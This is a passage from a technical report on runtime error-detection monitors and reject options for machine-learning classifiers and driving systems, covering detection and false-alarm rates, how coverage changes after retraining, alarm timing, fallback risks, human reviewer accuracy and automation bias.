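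Voting reduced the average error rate from 7.89% to 5.57%. For 65.9% of cases, the wrapper bounded the chance of an error at 0.72%. If the bound held and a system answered only these cases, it would give wrong answers in at most 0.47% of all cases. Rejecting the rest would catch at least 91% of errors, at a false-alarm rate of about 30%.

That would be strong evidence for a detection control, but there is some reason to doubt the 99.9%. The calibration images came from only 392 series, each altered in 28 ways, and Groß and colleagues found that errors within a series are strongly dependent. If the bounds treat the images as independent, they are too tight. The wrapper also gives every case in a group the same uncertainty, so it can't be used to identify which answers in an accepted group are wrong.

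### Credit that expires when the model changes

A monitor that uses the same sensor as the model can have the same blind spots. This applies to the learned monitor in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024), which takes the same inputs as the model and can trigger a switch to another system.

A separate sensor helps, but the detection rate still depends on which errors the model makes. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated a car with a learned driving system and a monitor that used lidar and no machine learning. They saved five versions of the driving system during training and tested each with the same monitor on 2,400 scenarios. Coverage in this table is the share of crashes that the monitor prevented:

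| Traffic | Version | Crashes per km, no monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Second | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | Fifth | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice the vehicles | Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice the vehicles | Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

The fifth version drove more safely on its own but crashed more often with the monitor. Training had removed many of the mistakes that the monitor could handle. An analyst who reused the second version's coverage for the fifth would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre across all traffic levels, instead of 0.174.

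Terrosi and colleagues caution that their simulated car was far too unsafe for the numbers to apply to real vehicles, and offer the result as proof that the effect can occur. The same effect could occur just as easily with a reject option. If retraining corrects 100 of the 150 errors that the threshold used to catch, the classifier now makes 100 errors and the threshold catches 50. The detection rate drops from 75% to 50%, and 50 failures are still silent. Credit for detection therefore applies only to the version of the model that was tested, and the developer has to measure the detection rate again after each retraining.

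### Alarms that come in time

An alarm that sounds too late to act on has no safety value, even if it is correct. Terrosi and colleagues let their monitor brake only in the last two seconds before a crash, a window they chose based on the car's top speed of 50 km/h, the time needed to detect the hazard and the braking distance. They counted earlier alarms as false because they weren't needed yet.

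In the running example, if 30 of the 150 alarms came after the deadline, the useful detection rate would fall to 60%, with a lower 95% bound of about 54%.

A softmax threshold is quick because the model produces the score along with its answer. Methods that compare several images take longer. At 30 images a second, collecting ten takes a third of a second, and a car at 50 km/h travels almost 5 metres in that time. That delay is usually small when reading a traffic sign, but it leaves less time for whatever has to happen next.

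### Fallbacks and the people who provide them

A fallback can itself cause harm. Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor that rejects unsafe landing zones for a drone that has lost its position. The monitor removed about 81% of the hazard when they evaluated zones individually, but only about a third when they evaluated where the drone finally landed. When the monitor rejects a safe zone, the drone may have to stop its motors and open a parachute wherever it is. Terrosi and colleagues note that in a car, hard braking after a false alarm can lead to a rear-end collision. Their simulation left out such accidents, so its results are a best case for the monitor.

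When a person decides the refused inputs, the person's mistakes count too. In the running example, there are 1,000 refused inputs, and the classifier had 850 of them right. A person who gets 95% of the 1,000 right makes 50 errors. Adding the 50 silent failures gives 100 errors, half as many as without the reject option. A person who gets only 85% right makes 150 errors, which brings the total back to 200. The reject option therefore reduces total errors only if the person is more accurate than the classifier on the refused inputs, which are likely to be hard for people too.

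The traffic-sign and handwritten-digit tests described earlier showed that people can be good enough at the recognition itself. But those tests included many easy images, and people only had to name what they saw. A driver has to notice the alarm, look up, understand the scene and act.

The driving studies offer little evidence on how drivers respond to warnings. Hecker and colleagues worked from recordings, so no driver had to respond to their monitor. Kuhn and colleagues predicted real interventions, but that doesn't show that a warned driver would intervene in time. With roughly 85 false alarms for every justified one, as estimated earlier, a driver could also reasonably start to ignore the monitor.

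The running example has a much lower ratio, with fewer than six false alarms for each real one. A car that passes 120 signs an hour would request help about 12 times an hour, and two of those requests would be justified. The ratio gets worse as the classifier improves. If its error rate fell from 2% to 0.2% and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, there would be about 58 false alarms for each real one.

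Automation bias can cancel the benefit of a reject option without anyone noticing. If reviewers see the classifier's suggestion and confirm it without checking in half of the refused cases, the useful detection rate falls from 75% to at most 37.5%, but the system's log would still show 150 errors sent for review. A developer can measure this effect by mixing known errors into the refused cases, keeping the false-alarm rate at its real level, and counting how many of those errors reviewers correct after hours of ordinary use.

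### Evidence from four kinds of mechanism

Earlier results translate into detection and false-alarm rates as follows. The first three rows come from CIFAR-10, though with different networks, and the last comes from a different task:

| Mechanism | Source | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax threshold | Corbière and colleagues | 51% | 5% |
| Learned predictor (ConfidNet) | Corbière and colleagues | 55% | 5% |
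| Certified softmax threshold, 1% target | Geifman and El-Yaniv | 89% | 17% |
| External lidar monitor | Terrosi and colleagues | 54–76% of crashes | 0.4–1% of time steps |

A developer can measure the detection rate of a bare softmax threshold, as with any other mechanism, by fixing the threshold and then counting how many new errors it catches. The threshold has the weakest case for failing independently of the model, because the score comes from the same computation as the answer. The developer can credit it with detecting errors on ambiguous inputs, such as a blurred speed limit sign, but should not credit it with detecting confident, systematic errors unless a test on exactly those errors supports this.

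**A learned predictor** can provide the same count and also learn to recognize a known type of error that softmax misses. The developer needs separate errors for training and testing, so 200 errors are soon used up. The gain over softmax in the table is only four percentage points, which doesn't by itself justify a better detection rating. Retraining the main model also changes the errors the predictor has learned to find.

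A certified threshold bounds accepted errors from above. It doesn't improve the ranking of the errors, and the 89% in the table comes from a stricter operating point that rejects more correct answers. A developer can turn the certificate into a detection claim by adding a lower bound on the model's error rate. In the running example, the selective risk is at most 0.70%, so at 90% coverage accepted errors make up at most 0.63% of inputs. The error rate without rejections is at least about 1.77%, so the detection rate is at least 1 − 0.63/1.77, or 64%, with at least 90% confidence. Counting the caught errors directly gives a better bound, 69% with 95% confidence.

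The certificate should also come with a description of the data behind it. Zhou and Wang found that, under a single 20% limit on accepted fakes, the share accepted was 0–2% for images from two AI generators and 23–30% for two others. They recommend that developers repeat the test over many data splits and report how they split the data, the type of bound and the permitted failure probability.

**An external monitor** is the most likely to catch the model's confident errors, especially if it uses another sensor. It can also react to objects that the model missed altogether. The developer still has to test it with the current version of the model, as the lidar monitor's falling coverage shows. The developer also has to convert its false-alarm rate into something a passenger would notice. At ten time steps a second, a rate of 0.4–1% means 144 to 360 steps with a false alarm per hour of driving,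 although consecutive steps may belong to the same alarm.
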